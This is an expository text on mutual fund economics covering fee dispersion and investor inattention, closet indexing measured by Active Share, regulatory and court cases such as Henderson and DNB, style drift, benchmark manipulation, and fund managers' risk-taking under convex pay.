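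Choi and colleagues deliberately chose funds whose advertised returns tended to be higher where fees were higher, so the task was harder than many real choices. The experiment is still good evidence against the industry's explanation, because participants overpaid when there was no service to buy. Choi and colleagues also calculated that retail investors in actual S&P 500 funds paid $206 million more in 2007 than the cheapest no-load fund would have charged. The excess was 58 percent of these investors' expenses, excluding loads, but only 0.12 percent of their assets, because most of the money was already in fairly cheap funds.

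### Movers and stayers

A manager collects fees from all existing investors, but competition depends on those who are currently choosing a fund. *Why Do Index Funds Have Market Power?* (Brown, Egan and colleagues, 2023) uses data on new sales from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how many investors in US index funds were choosing at any one time. The 2026 revision estimates that about 5 percent of retail investors reconsider their choice in a given month, so about 46 percent do so at least once a year.

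A household in the cheapest fund has no reason to move, and moving does not always help the others. If 5 percent of households choose afresh each month, and each household is equally likely to do so, only about one in twenty will go five years without choosing. Most people in expensive funds have therefore had chances to leave, and either chose badly or preferred something else about the fund. Brown and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this explanation. Average retail fees fall by 22 percent if everyone chooses every month, by 52 percent if everyone can compare funds easily, and by 81 percent if both are true.

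To separate confusion from taste, Brown and colleagues used 401(k) retirement plans, where savers choose from a short menu with standardized information. They assumed that these savers have very little difficulty comparing funds. But people in Choi's experiment chose badly even with a clear fee sheet, so some of what their model treats as taste may be confusion.

Attentive clients could protect everyone else if a manager had to cut fees for all clients in order to keep them. Whether that happens depends on how many of them there are. Take a fund with $1 billion, a 1 percent fee and a bad record, and suppose its attentive clients will leave unless the fee falls to 0.5 percent. If they own a share m of the fund, the manager earns

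$5 million after cutting the fee, or $10 million × (1 − m) after keeping it.

The manager earns more by keeping the fee than by cutting it when attentive clients own less than half the fund. If they own 20 percent, the manager earns $8 million by keeping the fee and letting them leave.

Gil-Bazo and Ruiz-Verdú (2009) found in *The Relation between Price and Performance in the Mutual Fund Industry* that US stock funds with worse performance before fees charged higher fees. Their explanation is that good managers have to compete for attentive clients, while bad managers, who have little chance of keeping those clients, can set fees for the ones who remain.

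Sheng, Simutin and Zhang (2023), in *Cheaper Is Not Better*, disputed this reading. They found that expensive funds prefer companies with low profits and heavy investment, whose shares tend to earn low returns. After adjusting for that preference, expensive funds beat cheap ones before expenses and did about equally well after them. This is closer to what would happen if investors were rational, as Berk and Green assume, since better managers would charge for their skill. But expensive funds' lower unadjusted returns are excusable only if clients wanted those kinds of companies, since clients who didn't know about the preference still earned less.

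Fee changes are better evidence that managers charge inattentive clients more. Vanguard, a low-cost fund company, introduced index funds in different parts of the market at different times. According to *Index Fund Entry and Financial Product Market Competition*, competing funds sold directly to investors then cut their fees by 5 percent of the average fee, while funds sold through brokers raised theirs by 6 percent. These changes are small, 0.05 and 0.06 percentage points on a 1 percent fee, but competition should not have raised any fees. The broker-sold funds probably raised theirs because their most price-conscious clients had left. Fund companies can also set separate fees for price-conscious and inattentive clients. Brown and colleagues found that institutions paid nearly one percentage point less than retail investors for identical index portfolios.

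### How far competition has lowered fees

The strongest evidence against weak discipline is that investors have moved a great deal of money to cheaper funds. In Li's figures, the average equity mutual fund investor's expense ratio fell by 0.64 percentage points from 1996 to 2025, though part of that fall reflects advice that savers now pay for separately. Roughly 0.40 points of the fall would have happened even if everyone had stayed in active funds, and the shift to index funds accounts for the other 0.24. Within active management, 93 percent of net new money in 2019 went to the cheapest tenth of funds, according to Morningstar figures cited by the CFA Institute.

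Net new money mostly reflects the choices of investors who move their money, and the average fee can fall a long way while many funds stay expensive. *The Persistence of Fee Dispersion among Mutual Funds* reports that differences in fees among otherwise similar funds hardly changed as the industry grew. Brown and colleagues found that cheap new index funds often needed about five years to attract substantial money. They estimated that exchange-traded funds, which are often cheap, lowered the average retail index fund fee by 39 percent. By their estimate, the fee would have fallen much further if investors had found it easier to compare funds and had reconsidered their choices more often.

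Clearer information helps somewhat. In 2012, a US rule required 401(k) plans to give savers a summary of each fund's fees and performance. Most of this information had been public but hard to find. Kronlund, Pool and colleagues found in *Out of Sight No More* that savers then paid more attention to expense ratios, especially in plans with large average contributions, and less so in plans with many funds to choose from. Savers also paid more attention to short-term performance, which is a much worse guide than fees.

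Switching to a cheaper fund is worthwhile even when done late. If the saver in the 1.1 percent fund switches to the 0.1 percent fund after ten years, she finishes with about $508,000. That is $50,000 less than if she had held the cheaper fund from the start, but $88,000 more than if she had never switched.

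## Closet indexing and style drift

A saver can compare the fees of two funds only if she knows what each manager does in return. Some managers do not deliver the service they sold. A closet indexer charges for active management but stays too close to the benchmark. A manager whose style drifts departs from the benchmark in ways clients did not agree to, for example by filling a large-company fund with small companies. Closet indexing looks like careful management because the fund never falls far behind the market, and clients can mistake style drift for skill.

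### Pricing the active part of a fund

Cremers and Petajisto (2007), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager*, a working paper that a journal published in 2009, introduced a measure called Active Share. It is the share of a fund's holdings that differs from its benchmark:

Active Share = ½ × the sum, over all stocks, of |fund weight − benchmark weight|.

The sum is halved because every dollar above the benchmark weight in one stock has to come from another stock. Here is a small portfolio:

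| Stock | Benchmark weight | Fund weight | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| C | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| E | 0% | 25% | 25 |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the Active Share is 40 percent. The other 60 percent of the fund overlaps with the benchmark, and the client could get much the same holdings from an index fund.

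Suppose this fund charges 1 percent and an index fund charges 0.1 percent. An index fund would charge 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06 percent of the client's money, for the overlapping part. The remaining 0.94 percent pays for the 40 percent that differs, which comes to 0.94 / 0.4 = 2.35 percent of that part a year. The stocks the manager overweighted must beat the ones she underweighted by 2.25 percentage points a year for the fund to match the index fund after fees. The same fee would come to 1.10 percent of the active part if the Active Share were 90 percent, and 4.60 percent if it were 20 percent.

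*Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto 2013) gives a reason to be suspicious of an active share below 50 percent. Only about half of an index, by value, beats the index, so a manager who holds more than half of it must own some stocks that she doesn't expect to beat it. She owns them to avoid falling behind the index, which may protect her career better than it serves her clients. Petajisto makes a judgment call and sets the cutoff for closet indexing higher, at 60 percent, so that a manager would have to choose from what she considers the best 40 percent of stocks.

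A fund with a low Active Share harms clients when it charges a stock-picker's fee on all their money, including the part that closely follows the index. The low Active Share is not harmful in itself, since a sensible client might put most of her money in an index fund and the rest with a highly active stock-picker, paying the higher fee only on the rest.

Active Share also misses some kinds of activity. If a manager picks one stock out of twenty in each of fifty industries and keeps the industries at their benchmark weights, her Active Share is about 95 percent, but her tracking error is low because the bets mostly cancel out. A manager who puts a little extra into technology stocks, which move together, can have a low Active Share and a high tracking error. Petajisto therefore looks for closet indexers among funds that score low on both measures.

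### How common it is and how clients fare

Cremers and Petajisto studied US stock funds from 1980 to 2003 and found that the funds with the highest Active Share beat their benchmarks, while those with the lowest trailed. Petajisto extended the data to 2009. His results for 1990 to 2009 weight all funds equally:

| Type of fund | Active Share | Tracking error | Expense ratio | Net return minus benchmark |
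|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified stock pickers | 97% | 8.5% | 1.41% | +1.26% |
| Concentrated | 98% | 15.8% | 1.60% | −0.25% |
| Bets on sectors or styles | 79% | 10.4% | 1.34% | −1.28% |
| Moderately active | 83% | 5.9% | 1.25% | −0.52% |
| Closet indexers | 59% | 3.5% | 1.05% | −0.91% |

The closet indexers roughly matched their benchmarks before costs and trailed them after costs by most of their fee. This shortfall was the most statistically significant result in the table, with a t-statistic of −3.4, though it was not the largest loss. The stock pickers' gain had a t-statistic of just under 2.

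These results are hard to reconcile with Berk and Green's innocent explanation for indexing part of an active fund, because the active part of the closet indexers Petajisto studied did not earn enough to cover the fee.

At the end of 2009, only about 216 of some 1,300 non-index funds in Petajisto's data had an Active Share below 60 percent, but they held about a third of all mutual fund assets. Closet indexers tend to be large, but the history of Fidelity Magellan suggests that size alone doesn't explain closet indexing. Magellan's assets grew from $20 billion to $55 billion under Jeffrey Vinik while its Active Share rose from 62 to 76 percent. Under his successor, Robert Stansky, Active Share fell to 40 percent within two years and later settled around 34 percent. The fund then trailed the S&P 500 by about 1 percent a year for ten years, which was roughly its fees. Stansky denied being a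 closet indexer.

Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Indexing and Active Fund Management*, applied the 60 percent cutoff to funds in 32 countries from 2002 to 2010. Closet indexers managed about 20 percent of fund assets worldwide. In most countries they cost about as much as truly active funds, with averages of 1.64 and 1.66 percent a year including part of any sales load. Where index funds were cheaper, active managers charged less and departed further from their benchmarks. Active funds' fees also fell, and their departures from benchmarks grew, after countries passed pension laws that brought in more index funds, which is better evidence that competition was the cause. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge, however, that holdings don't show whether a manager never looked for good investments or looked hard and found few.

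In the European Union, funds don't have to publish Active Share, so Danieli, Harris and Pichini (2020), in *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes*, a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), relied mainly on returns. They flagged a fund if it met all of these conditions in a given year:

- a tracking error below 3 percent
- an R² above 95 percent, meaning that the benchmark explained more than 95 percent of the variation in the fund's returns
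- a beta between 0.95 and 1.05, meaning that the fund moved almost one for one with the benchmark

Almost 11 percent of the funds in their sample met the test in 2018. From 2010 to 2018, flagged funds trailed other active funds by 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points a year after costs, and were only 0.06 to 0.08 points cheaper. The performance comparison may not adjust for risk as intended, because the average alpha in the paper's summary table is 9.7 percent, which looks more like an ordinary return. Danieli and colleagues also found that, with their full set of controls, the link between Active Share and alpha became insignificant when they measured Active Share against the benchmark in each fund's own prospectus. Neither caveat affects the finding about price. EU index funds cost around 0.3 percent at the time and active funds 1.42 percent, so closet indexers passed on almost none of what they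 could save by following an index.

### The dispute over Active Share

In *Deactivating Active Share*, Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (2016) reexamined the data behind the original US results. Funds with a high Active Share mostly had small-company benchmarks, and funds with a low one mostly had large-company benchmarks. The small-company indexes did badly over the period after adjusting for risk, which made the funds measured against them look good. Active Share was correlated with benchmark returns but did not predict the funds' own returns. Among funds with the same benchmark, a higher Active Share was associated with worse performance about as often as with better. The money manager AQR, in a summary of the paper on its website, calls the earlier result "entirely driven" by benchmark type.

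Petajisto had already tested part of this objection. When he divided funds into three groups by the size of the companies they held and ranked them within each group, the stock pickers still beat their benchmarks by 0.89 percent a year after fees and did significantly better than the closet indexers. Adjusting returns for company size, value and momentum did not remove the gain either. But three size groups are much coarser than individual benchmarks, so his test doesn't fully answer Frazzini and colleagues. A client would be unwise to hire a manager just because her Active Share is 95 percent.

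A manager who holds most of the index and charges 1 percent will probably trail it by close to 1 percent. This is an argument against closet indexing whether or not bolder managers do any better.

A fixed cutoff has become harder to defend as indexes have become more concentrated. The ten largest companies made up roughly 40 percent of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, about twice the top ten's share a decade earlier. Suppose a manager holds those ten at their index weights because she thinks the market has priced them fairly, and picks everything else from outside the index. Her Active Share is 60 percent, right at the cutoff. The same approach would have given her 80 percent when the top ten made up 20 percent of the index. Concentration can also raise Active Share, since leaving out one company with 7 percent of the index adds as much as 7 points. Legal limits on large positions force some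 managers to hold less than the index weight of the biggest companies, which raises their Active Share regardless of their judgment.

Tracking error also varies with market conditions. Petajisto found that managers took smaller active positions when individual stocks' returns differed more, perhaps to keep tracking error within a target. EFAMA, the European fund industry's association, also objects in its *Report on Closet Index Funds* that Active Share measures a fund's holdings on a single day and varies with market conditions. These are good reasons to compare a fund with others that had the same benchmark at the same time, and to ask the manager for an explanation before accusing her of closet indexing.

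### What clients got back

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Henderson Investment Funds £1,867,900, according to its *Final Notice* (2019). In November 2011, Henderson's investment manager had decided to manage two funds, one Japanese and one North American, less actively. It told institutional clients and offered to run the funds for them free of charge, according to Morningstar's *Henderson Fined £1.9m for Fund Failings*, but it did not tell the more than 4,500 retail investors. *Investment firm fined £1.9m over 'closet tracker' funds* (Tasman-Jones, 2019) reports that they kept paying up to 1.5 percent a year until August 2016. They learned only in September 2016 that Henderson had overcharged them and that they could claim compensation. The case is unusually clear evidence of an agency problem because the manager made the same change for all clients in the same funds but treated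 them differently according to how likely they were to notice. By early 2018, UK fund companies had agreed to pay about £34 million to investors in closet index funds.

The New York Attorney General obtained information for investors but no refunds. His office surveyed 14 large fund companies and found that 13 did not give Active Share to retail investors, although all of them gave it to institutions to some extent, according to Financial Advisor's *N.Y. Attorney General Forces Fund Groups To Disclose Active Share*. The 13 agreed to publish it every quarter for more than 400 funds, as ThinkAdvisor's *13 Big Fund Firms to Report Active Share to All Investors* (2018) describes. Since many savers overlook even the expense ratio, few of them are likely to look up a less familiar number. Publication may still help advisers and journalists. (US investors who want money back usually have to rely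 on a separate law about excessive fees.)

Norwegian investors did much better in the Supreme Court of Norway's *DNB Asset Management AS v. The Norwegian Consumer Council* (2020), a class action for around 180,000 investors in funds run by the country's largest bank. From 2010 to 2014, DNB charged 1.8 percent a year for these funds and 0.3 percent for its index funds. The funds in the case had an average Active Share of 12.25 percent and an average tracking error of 1.28 percent. By the arithmetic above, clients paid about 12.5 percent a year for the actively managed part.

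DNB argued that it owed clients only a genuine chance of beating the index after costs, and that it had chosen a low-risk way to provide one. Its record gave this argument some support. The funds had beaten the index by 2.13 percent a year after expenses from 2005 to 2009, and the Consumer Council did not dispute the quality of DNB's research. The trial court had ruled for DNB.

The Supreme Court of Norway instead asked what an ordinary saver would have expected from the fund documents. The documents promised the "highest possible relative performance", but also said that the portfolio would largely reflect the market. The judges reasoned that a saver could not expect large departures from the index, particularly since a few companies dominate the Oslo exchange, but could expect active risk that was moderate compared with similar funds. DNB's funds had the lowest Active Share and tracking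 error of the Norwegian funds in the comparisons before the court, and DNB's own guidelines called for a tracking error of 2 to 4 percent. The judges gave little weight to the earlier good results because much of the gain came in 2009, after the financial crisis.

DNB also argued that clients had lost nothing, since more active management might have done worse. The court replied that an informed investor who wanted little active management could have combined an index fund with a more active one and paid less. For instance, someone with 84 percent of her money in DNB's index fund and 16 percent in a fund charging 1.8 percent with an Active Share of 75 percent would have had about the same overall Active Share and paid 0.54 percent a year in fees.

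All five judges upheld a refund of 0.8 percent a year. This was less than the comparison would imply because DNB had done real research and acted on some of it. The refund came to about NOK 286 million, or NOK 1,590 per investor, plus NOK 63 million for missed returns. After the appeal court set these terms, Reuters' *Norway's DNB faces compensation bill for overcharging fund investors* (2019) put the total at half of what the council had claimed. Even after the refund, clients had paid about 6 percent a year for the active part.

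DNB had to pay the council's legal costs of about NOK 18 million. No single investor would have spent that much to recover less than NOK 2,000. Norwegian law allowed the council to sue on behalf of everyone who did not opt out, and only 89 people opted out.

### Detecting style drift

An analyst can look for style drift in a fund's returns or in its holdings. The returns method, which William Sharpe developed, finds the mix of indexes that best imitates the fund:

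fund return = w₁ × large-company index + w₂ × small-company index + … + residual.

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The analyst repeats the estimate over successive periods, often 36 months long, and watches how the weights change. This method needs only public prices and picks up the effect of derivatives, but it is slow to detect changes. If a large-company fund moved half its money into small companies a year ago, a 36-month estimate will show roughly 17 percent in small companies, because two-thirds of the data come from before the move.

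Style drift is visible in a fund's holdings as soon as the fund discloses them. An analyst classifies each stock by size, price relative to book value, and recent returns, then averages these measures across the portfolio. This method can miss trades made between disclosure dates, and lists of stocks may leave out derivatives.

Holdings also help separate a manager's decisions from market movements. Suppose a small-company fund has 5 percent of its money in a company whose shares triple while everything else stays flat. That company is now 14 percent of the fund and may no longer be small, even though the manager has not traded. An analyst can see what the manager did by comparing the actual portfolio with the one the fund would have had if the manager had not traded.

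### Choosing and changing the benchmark

A manager can also make performance look better without changing the portfolio, by choosing a benchmark that is easier to beat. In *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Sensoy (2009) found that almost a third of diversified, actively managed US stock funds named a benchmark that did not match their style in company size or in value versus growth. Investors responded to performance against these benchmarks even after Sensoy accounted for performance against better-matched ones. A fund could therefore attract money for returns that came from its style rather than its manager's skill.

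A poorly matched benchmark also distorts Active Share. A fund that closely tracks large-company stocks but names a small-company index as its benchmark will have an Active Share near 100 percent. Cremers and colleagues therefore used benchmarks assigned by a data firm instead of those managers chose. But the assigned benchmark may differ from the one that investors see and the manager has publicly committed to.

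A fund can make its past performance look better by changing its benchmark. Suppose a fund earned 8 percent a year over five years while its index earned 10 percent. If the manager switches to an index that earned 7 percent, a 2-point shortfall becomes a 1-point lead, though clients' returns are the same. Mullally and Rossi, in *Moving the Goalposts?*, found that US funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones. Funds with high fees, poor performance or sales through brokers were more likely to do this, and they attracted more money afterwards while continuing to underperform their peers. Honest corrections of a badly chosen index would not consistently favor the fund, so the pattern points to self-interest. US funds must now also show returns for an index of the overall stock or bond market, which makes this harder, although they can still add a narrower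 index.

Bond fund managers can misstate risk more directly. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compared the credit quality that US bond funds reported to Morningstar with the bonds they held. About 30 percent of funds appeared safer than they were. Riskier bonds usually pay more interest, so these funds seemed to beat peers that reported similar risk, and they received higher Morningstar ratings and more money from investors. Their returns were mediocre compared with those of funds with the same actual risk. Morningstar disputed the findings. Bonds without a public rating complicate any such comparison, because a manager may honestly judge one to be safer than an outsider would.

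### Fund names

A fund's name can influence savers even when its portfolio does not change. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, found that US funds that changed their names to match a popular style attracted 28 percent more money than expected over the next year, with no improvement in performance. The increase in inflows was similar whether or not the holdings matched the new name.

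Since 2001, an SEC rule has required a fund whose name suggests a particular type of investment to put at least 80 percent of its assets there. In 2023, the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest a characteristic, such as "growth", "value" or an environmental theme. The amended rule also requires funds to check their portfolios at least quarterly and generally gives them 90 days to correct a breach. In March 2025, the SEC postponed compliance to June 2026 for larger fund groups and December 2026 for smaller ones. ESMA also applies an 80 percent threshold to EU funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names.

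These rules limit the most obvious style drift but let a manager invest the last fifth of the money quite differently. They do nothing about closet indexing, since a fund that copies a large-company index easily meets the requirements for using "large-company" in its name.

### When drift serves the client

Holding a manager strictly to a style can hurt clients. A small-company manager whose best stock tripled would have to sell it to restore the fund's style, which incurs trading costs and may leave clients with a tax bill. A manager may also see few good investments within the stated limits and better ones just outside them.

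Even a profitable departure from a manager's mandate can upset the client's overall allocation. Suppose a pension plan gives $50 million to a manager who invests in large companies and $50 million to one who invests in small companies. If the second manager moves half her portfolio into large companies, the plan has $75 million there, though its trustees never chose that allocation. The plan may also be paying small-company fees on the $25 million she moved.

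The evidence on whether such moves pay off is mixed. In Petajisto's data, funds that bet on sectors and styles trailed by 2.19 percent a year after he adjusted for their exposure to market risk, company size, value and momentum. Danieli and colleagues found that European funds with higher tracking errors tended to do better. Neither result separates moves that clients had agreed to from moves they hadn't. A manager can ask for wider limits before using them, without revealing any particular trade, and clients who dislike the change can then leave.

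## Risk-taking under pay that rewards gains more than it punishes losses

A manager can change how much risk a fund takes without leaving its stated style, and her pay may give her a reason to do so even when clients gain nothing from it. Suppose she runs $100 million, receives 20 percent of any gain and bears no part of a loss. A bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 5 percent earns her $1 million half the time and nothing the other half, so her expected fee is $0.5 million. With an even chance of gaining or losing 20 percent, her expected fee is $2 million. Both bets have an expected return of zero before fees, so the client's expected loss equals the manager's expected fee and is four times as large with the riskier bet.

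Economists call such pay convex, meaning that it rises with gains by more than it falls with losses. It works like a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. Someone with an option to buy a share at $100 profits if the share ends at $120 and can ignore it if it ends at $80, so an option is worth more when the share price varies more. The manager's fee has the same form:

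fee = 20% × max(0, final value − threshold).

The threshold might be the fund's value at the start of the year, its high-water mark, or what the benchmark would have earned. How much the manager gains from extra risk depends on how close the fund is to that threshold. In the table below, the fund's gain or loss over the rest of the year follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and she can double its standard deviation from $10 million to $20 million.

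| Fund's value now | Expected fee, lower risk | Expected fee, higher risk | Reward for doubling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million below threshold | $0.02 million | $0.33 million | $0.3 million |
| $10 million below | $0.17 million | $0.79 million | $0.6 million |
| At threshold | $0.80 million | $1.60 million | $0.8 million |
| $10 million above | $2.17 million | $2.79 million | $0.6 million |
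| $20 million above | $4.02 million | $4.33 million | $0.3 million |

Extra risk is worth the most dollars to a manager right at the threshold. It is worth fewer dollars to a manager far below it, but she would otherwise earn almost nothing.

### Who has convex pay

Hedge fund managers have convex pay because their contracts give them a share of profits. Mutual fund companies in the United States mostly charge a flat percentage of assets, and if they charge a performance fee, the law requires it to fall for bad results as much as it rises for good ones. Their income may still be convex if investors put more money into winning funds than they withdraw from losing ones. Sirri and Tufano found this pattern, but Spiegel and Zhang disputed it.

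The manager who picks a fund's stocks has a separate contract with the fund company. In the strategy+business article *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus: 100 percent of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50 percent for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. Under this plan, a manager just below the median in November loses no bonus by finishing last. In *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan cite evidence that the pay of more than 79 percent of US fund managers depends on performance against a benchmark, generally with no penalty for falling short.

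### Mutual fund tournaments

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared the fund business to a tournament that ends each December. A manager who trails at midyear has little to lose by gambling, while one who leads has a reason to play safe. They tested this idea on 334 US growth funds, treating each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. They classed funds as midyear winners or losers, depending on whether their returns were above or below the median, and then calculated

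risk ratio = standard deviation of returns after midyear / standard deviation before.

More than half of the midyear losers had an above-median risk ratio, compared with the half or so expected if midyear rank had nothing to do with risk. The effect was absent in the first six years and grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. The test shows only that the two groups differed, so the losers may have raised risk, the winners may have cut it, or both.

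A fund's returns can also become more volatile because its stocks do, without any decision by the manager. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, avoided this problem by comparing the stocks that funds held in September with those they held in December. They first used data on growth and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992 to estimate how flows depended on performance, then worked out whether a fund with a given return so far that year would attract more money, on average, by taking more risk or less. Funds changed their portfolios in the directions these estimates predicted. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009) explain in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* that funds well ahead of their peers, like trailing funds, could also take more risk, in their case in the hope of reaching lists of top performers.

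### Problems with measuring risk

Six monthly returns give a poor estimate of a fund's risk. If returns are normal and independent, the estimate is typically off by about a third, compared with about 6 percent for half a year of daily returns. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse 2001) repeated the midyear test with daily data and found that losers did not raise risk more than winners did. If anything, they raised it less. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates caused by correlation between a fund's daily returns.

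Mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low risk to move back toward the average, can also look like tournament behavior. In a rising market, the riskiest funds tend to be ahead at midyear. If their risk then falls back toward normal, they will look like leaders protecting their position.

Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009), in *Mutual Fund Risk*, tried to separate deliberate changes in risk from accidental ones, using the holdings of 3,142 US funds from 1991 to 2006. They ranked each fund's stocks by how much they added to the portfolio's risk, then checked whether the fund had systematically bought at one end of the ranking and sold at the other. Among the funds that had, past returns barely predicted whether a fund raised or lowered its risk. More funds deliberately reduced tracking error than increased it. The method may miss a manager who gambles on one or two stocks, because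 it looks for a pattern across the whole portfolio. The findings are still considerable evidence against the idea that trailing managers routinely gamble.

### What a trailing manager would do

A manager who trails her rivals has to invest differently from them to catch up, but that doesn't have to make her fund more volatile. Suppose the market has a standard deviation of 16 percent, and a trailing fund that holds roughly the whole market moves half its money into cash. The fund's standard deviation falls to 8 percent, while its tracking error rises from about zero to 8 percent. If the market then drops, the fund overtakes its rivals.

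According to Cullen and colleagues, Chen and Pennacchi (2009) found in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?* that managers of poorly performing funds tended to increase tracking error but not total volatility. If managers care about their results relative to a benchmark, the tests of total volatility by Brown, Harlow and Starks and by Busse measured the wrong kind of risk.

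Tournament models differ on whether leading or trailing managers should take more risk. In a model in Basak and Makarov's *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (2010), each manager wants to finish far from the industry average and can hold a stock or a bond, but can't borrow or bet on falling prices. A manager who has turned $100 into $120 gains or loses $24 when the stock moves 20 percent, while one who is down to $90 gains or loses only $18. The stock therefore does more to set the leader apart, and in equilibrium the leaders hold the stock and the trailing managers hold the bond. Basak and Makarov argue that results such as Busse's are consistent with a tournament. They may be, but a difference in risk-taking in either direction is weak evidence that managers are competing in a tournament, because one tournament model predicts that losers will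 gamble and another predicts that winners will.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) argue in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that a manager leading many rivals should cut risk only if she is far ahead, because at least one rival is likely to get lucky and overcome a small lead. They tested this with daily returns from 1999 to 2022, ranking funds against others of the same style. Funds in the top fifth at midyear then cut their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did, and those with larger leads cut it further. The median fund in the top fifth was 1.5 points above the cutoff for that group. On their estimates, a fund 3.35 points above the cutoff would cut volatility by about 1.1 points more than that median fund, a modest change for funds with an average volatility of 20 percent.

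This finding changes the interpretation of the original tournament result, because a gap between winners and losers can appear even if the losers don't gamble. Funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points relative to the middle. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton could not explain this with their model and suggested that the managers feared losing their jobs.

### Fear of dismissal

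A trailing manager who takes more risk is more likely to earn a bonus, but also more likely to do so badly that she gets fired. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008) argued in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* that the stock market determines whether the bonus or the threat of dismissal matters more. After the market rises, money flows into funds, bonuses grow and new jobs are plentiful. After it falls, companies close weak funds and dismiss managers, and even the winners attract little new money.

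They tested this on US funds from 1980 to 2003. To isolate managers' choices, they calculated how risky each fund's second-half portfolio would have been if its stocks had stayed as volatile as in the first half. When the market was up at midyear, trailing managers raised risk more than leading ones. In the seven years when it was down, trailing managers raised risk less than leading ones. The difference between the best- and worst-ranked managers in those years was about a tenth of the average fund's risk. Over all 24 years the two effects canceled out, so midyear rank seemed not to matter. This may be why studies of different periods had disagreed.

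However, mean reversion could produce a similar pattern. Risky funds tend to lead in rising markets and cautious funds in falling ones. If both later move toward average risk, the leaders will cut risk after a rise and add it after a fall, whether or not managers fear losing their jobs. Kempf and colleagues' results held after an adjustment for funds that had turned out riskier or safer than their managers intended. But some funds are risky by design, and the adjustment would not fully account for their mean reversion.

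### Evidence from bonus contracts

Managers in the same market have different contracts, so comparing them is a better test of how pay affects risk-taking. Lee and colleagues collected the stated pay terms of managers in a sample of 3,265 US stock funds and studied their risk-taking from 2000 to 2013. Managers whose midyear returns were close to their benchmark increased risk the most, as the option calculation predicts. The effect was strongest among managers whose contracts named a clear benchmark and absent among those without performance pay. It disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced each fund's benchmark with a random one.

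Companies choose how to pay their managers, so bonuses may attract bolder people, even though Lee and colleagues matched funds with and without performance pay on other characteristics. Boldness alone would not explain why managers with bonuses took more risk when they were near the benchmark than when they were comfortably ahead of it or moderately behind it. Mean reversion doesn't explain this pattern well either, since it should also affect managers who earn no bonus.

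Once Lee and colleagues accounted for a fund's distance from its benchmark, the incentive to attract flows no longer predicted changes in risk. Flows may have mattered more in earlier decades. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, but not afterwards, low performers took more risk toward the end of the year, and that managers shifted risk less when flows favored winners less strongly.

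### What changes in risk cost clients

A change in risk does not have to hurt clients. As Huang and colleagues point out, clients who know about the change can adjust the rest of their savings. A manager may also take more risk because she has found better investments, in which case her clients should do well.

Funds that increased their risk usually did badly afterward. Huang and colleagues studied 2,335 US stock funds from 1980 to 2006. They calculated how volatile each fund's current portfolio would have been over the previous three years, then subtracted the volatility of the fund's actual returns. Because both figures cover the same period, a general rise in market volatility doesn't count as a decision to take more risk. Funds that raised risk the most went on to have an alpha of −2.6 percent a year, compared with −0.7 percent for funds that kept it steady, a difference of $190 a year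 on a $10,000 investment.

The losses were concentrated in funds that took more risk specific to companies or industries, for example by holding fewer stocks. Funds that held less cash or bought stocks that swing more with the market lost much less, so failed market timing was not the main problem. Trading costs probably weren't either, because the poor results appeared mostly in funds that traded little.

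Expensive funds earn more from each dollar they attract, so they have more to gain from gambling. Among funds with above-median expense ratios, 14.7 percent raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and those that did had an alpha of −2.9 percent. For cheaper funds, the figures were 10.5 percent and −1.2 percent. This pattern fits the explanation that managers gamble to attract money. It could also arise without that motive if expensive funds employ more weak managers who bet heavily on a few stocks because they overrate their own judgment.

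Lee and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' method to estimate that risk-taking linked to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year. That estimate is too high if some managers who raised risk would have performed poorly anyway.

### Hedge funds and high-water marks

A high-water mark reduces a hedge fund manager's reward for risk but does not remove it. Suppose the manager from the first example makes one bet a year for two years, each with an even chance of gaining or losing $20 million. Without a high-water mark, each bet earns her $2 million on average, for a total of $4 million. With one, a gain in the second year earns no fee if it only makes up for a loss in the first, so her expected total falls to $3 million.

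A high-water mark can also encourage a manager who is far below it to take more risk. In the table above, a manager who is $20 million below the threshold raises her expected fee from about $17,000 to $333,000 by doubling the fund's risk. She may see little reason for caution, particularly if she expects clients to leave and the fund to close.

If the manager has her own money in the fund, she shares in its losses. Suppose all her wealth is in the fund and a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to her however rich she is, a common assumption in economics. If she owns $10 million of the $100 million fund, the 20 percent bet either raises her wealth by 56 percent, including her fee from clients, or lowers it by 20 percent, so she takes it. If she owns $50 million, winning raises her wealth by only 24 percent, while losing still lowers it by 20 percent. Since 1.24 × 0.8 is less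 than 1, she turns the bet down, though she would still accept the 5 percent bet.

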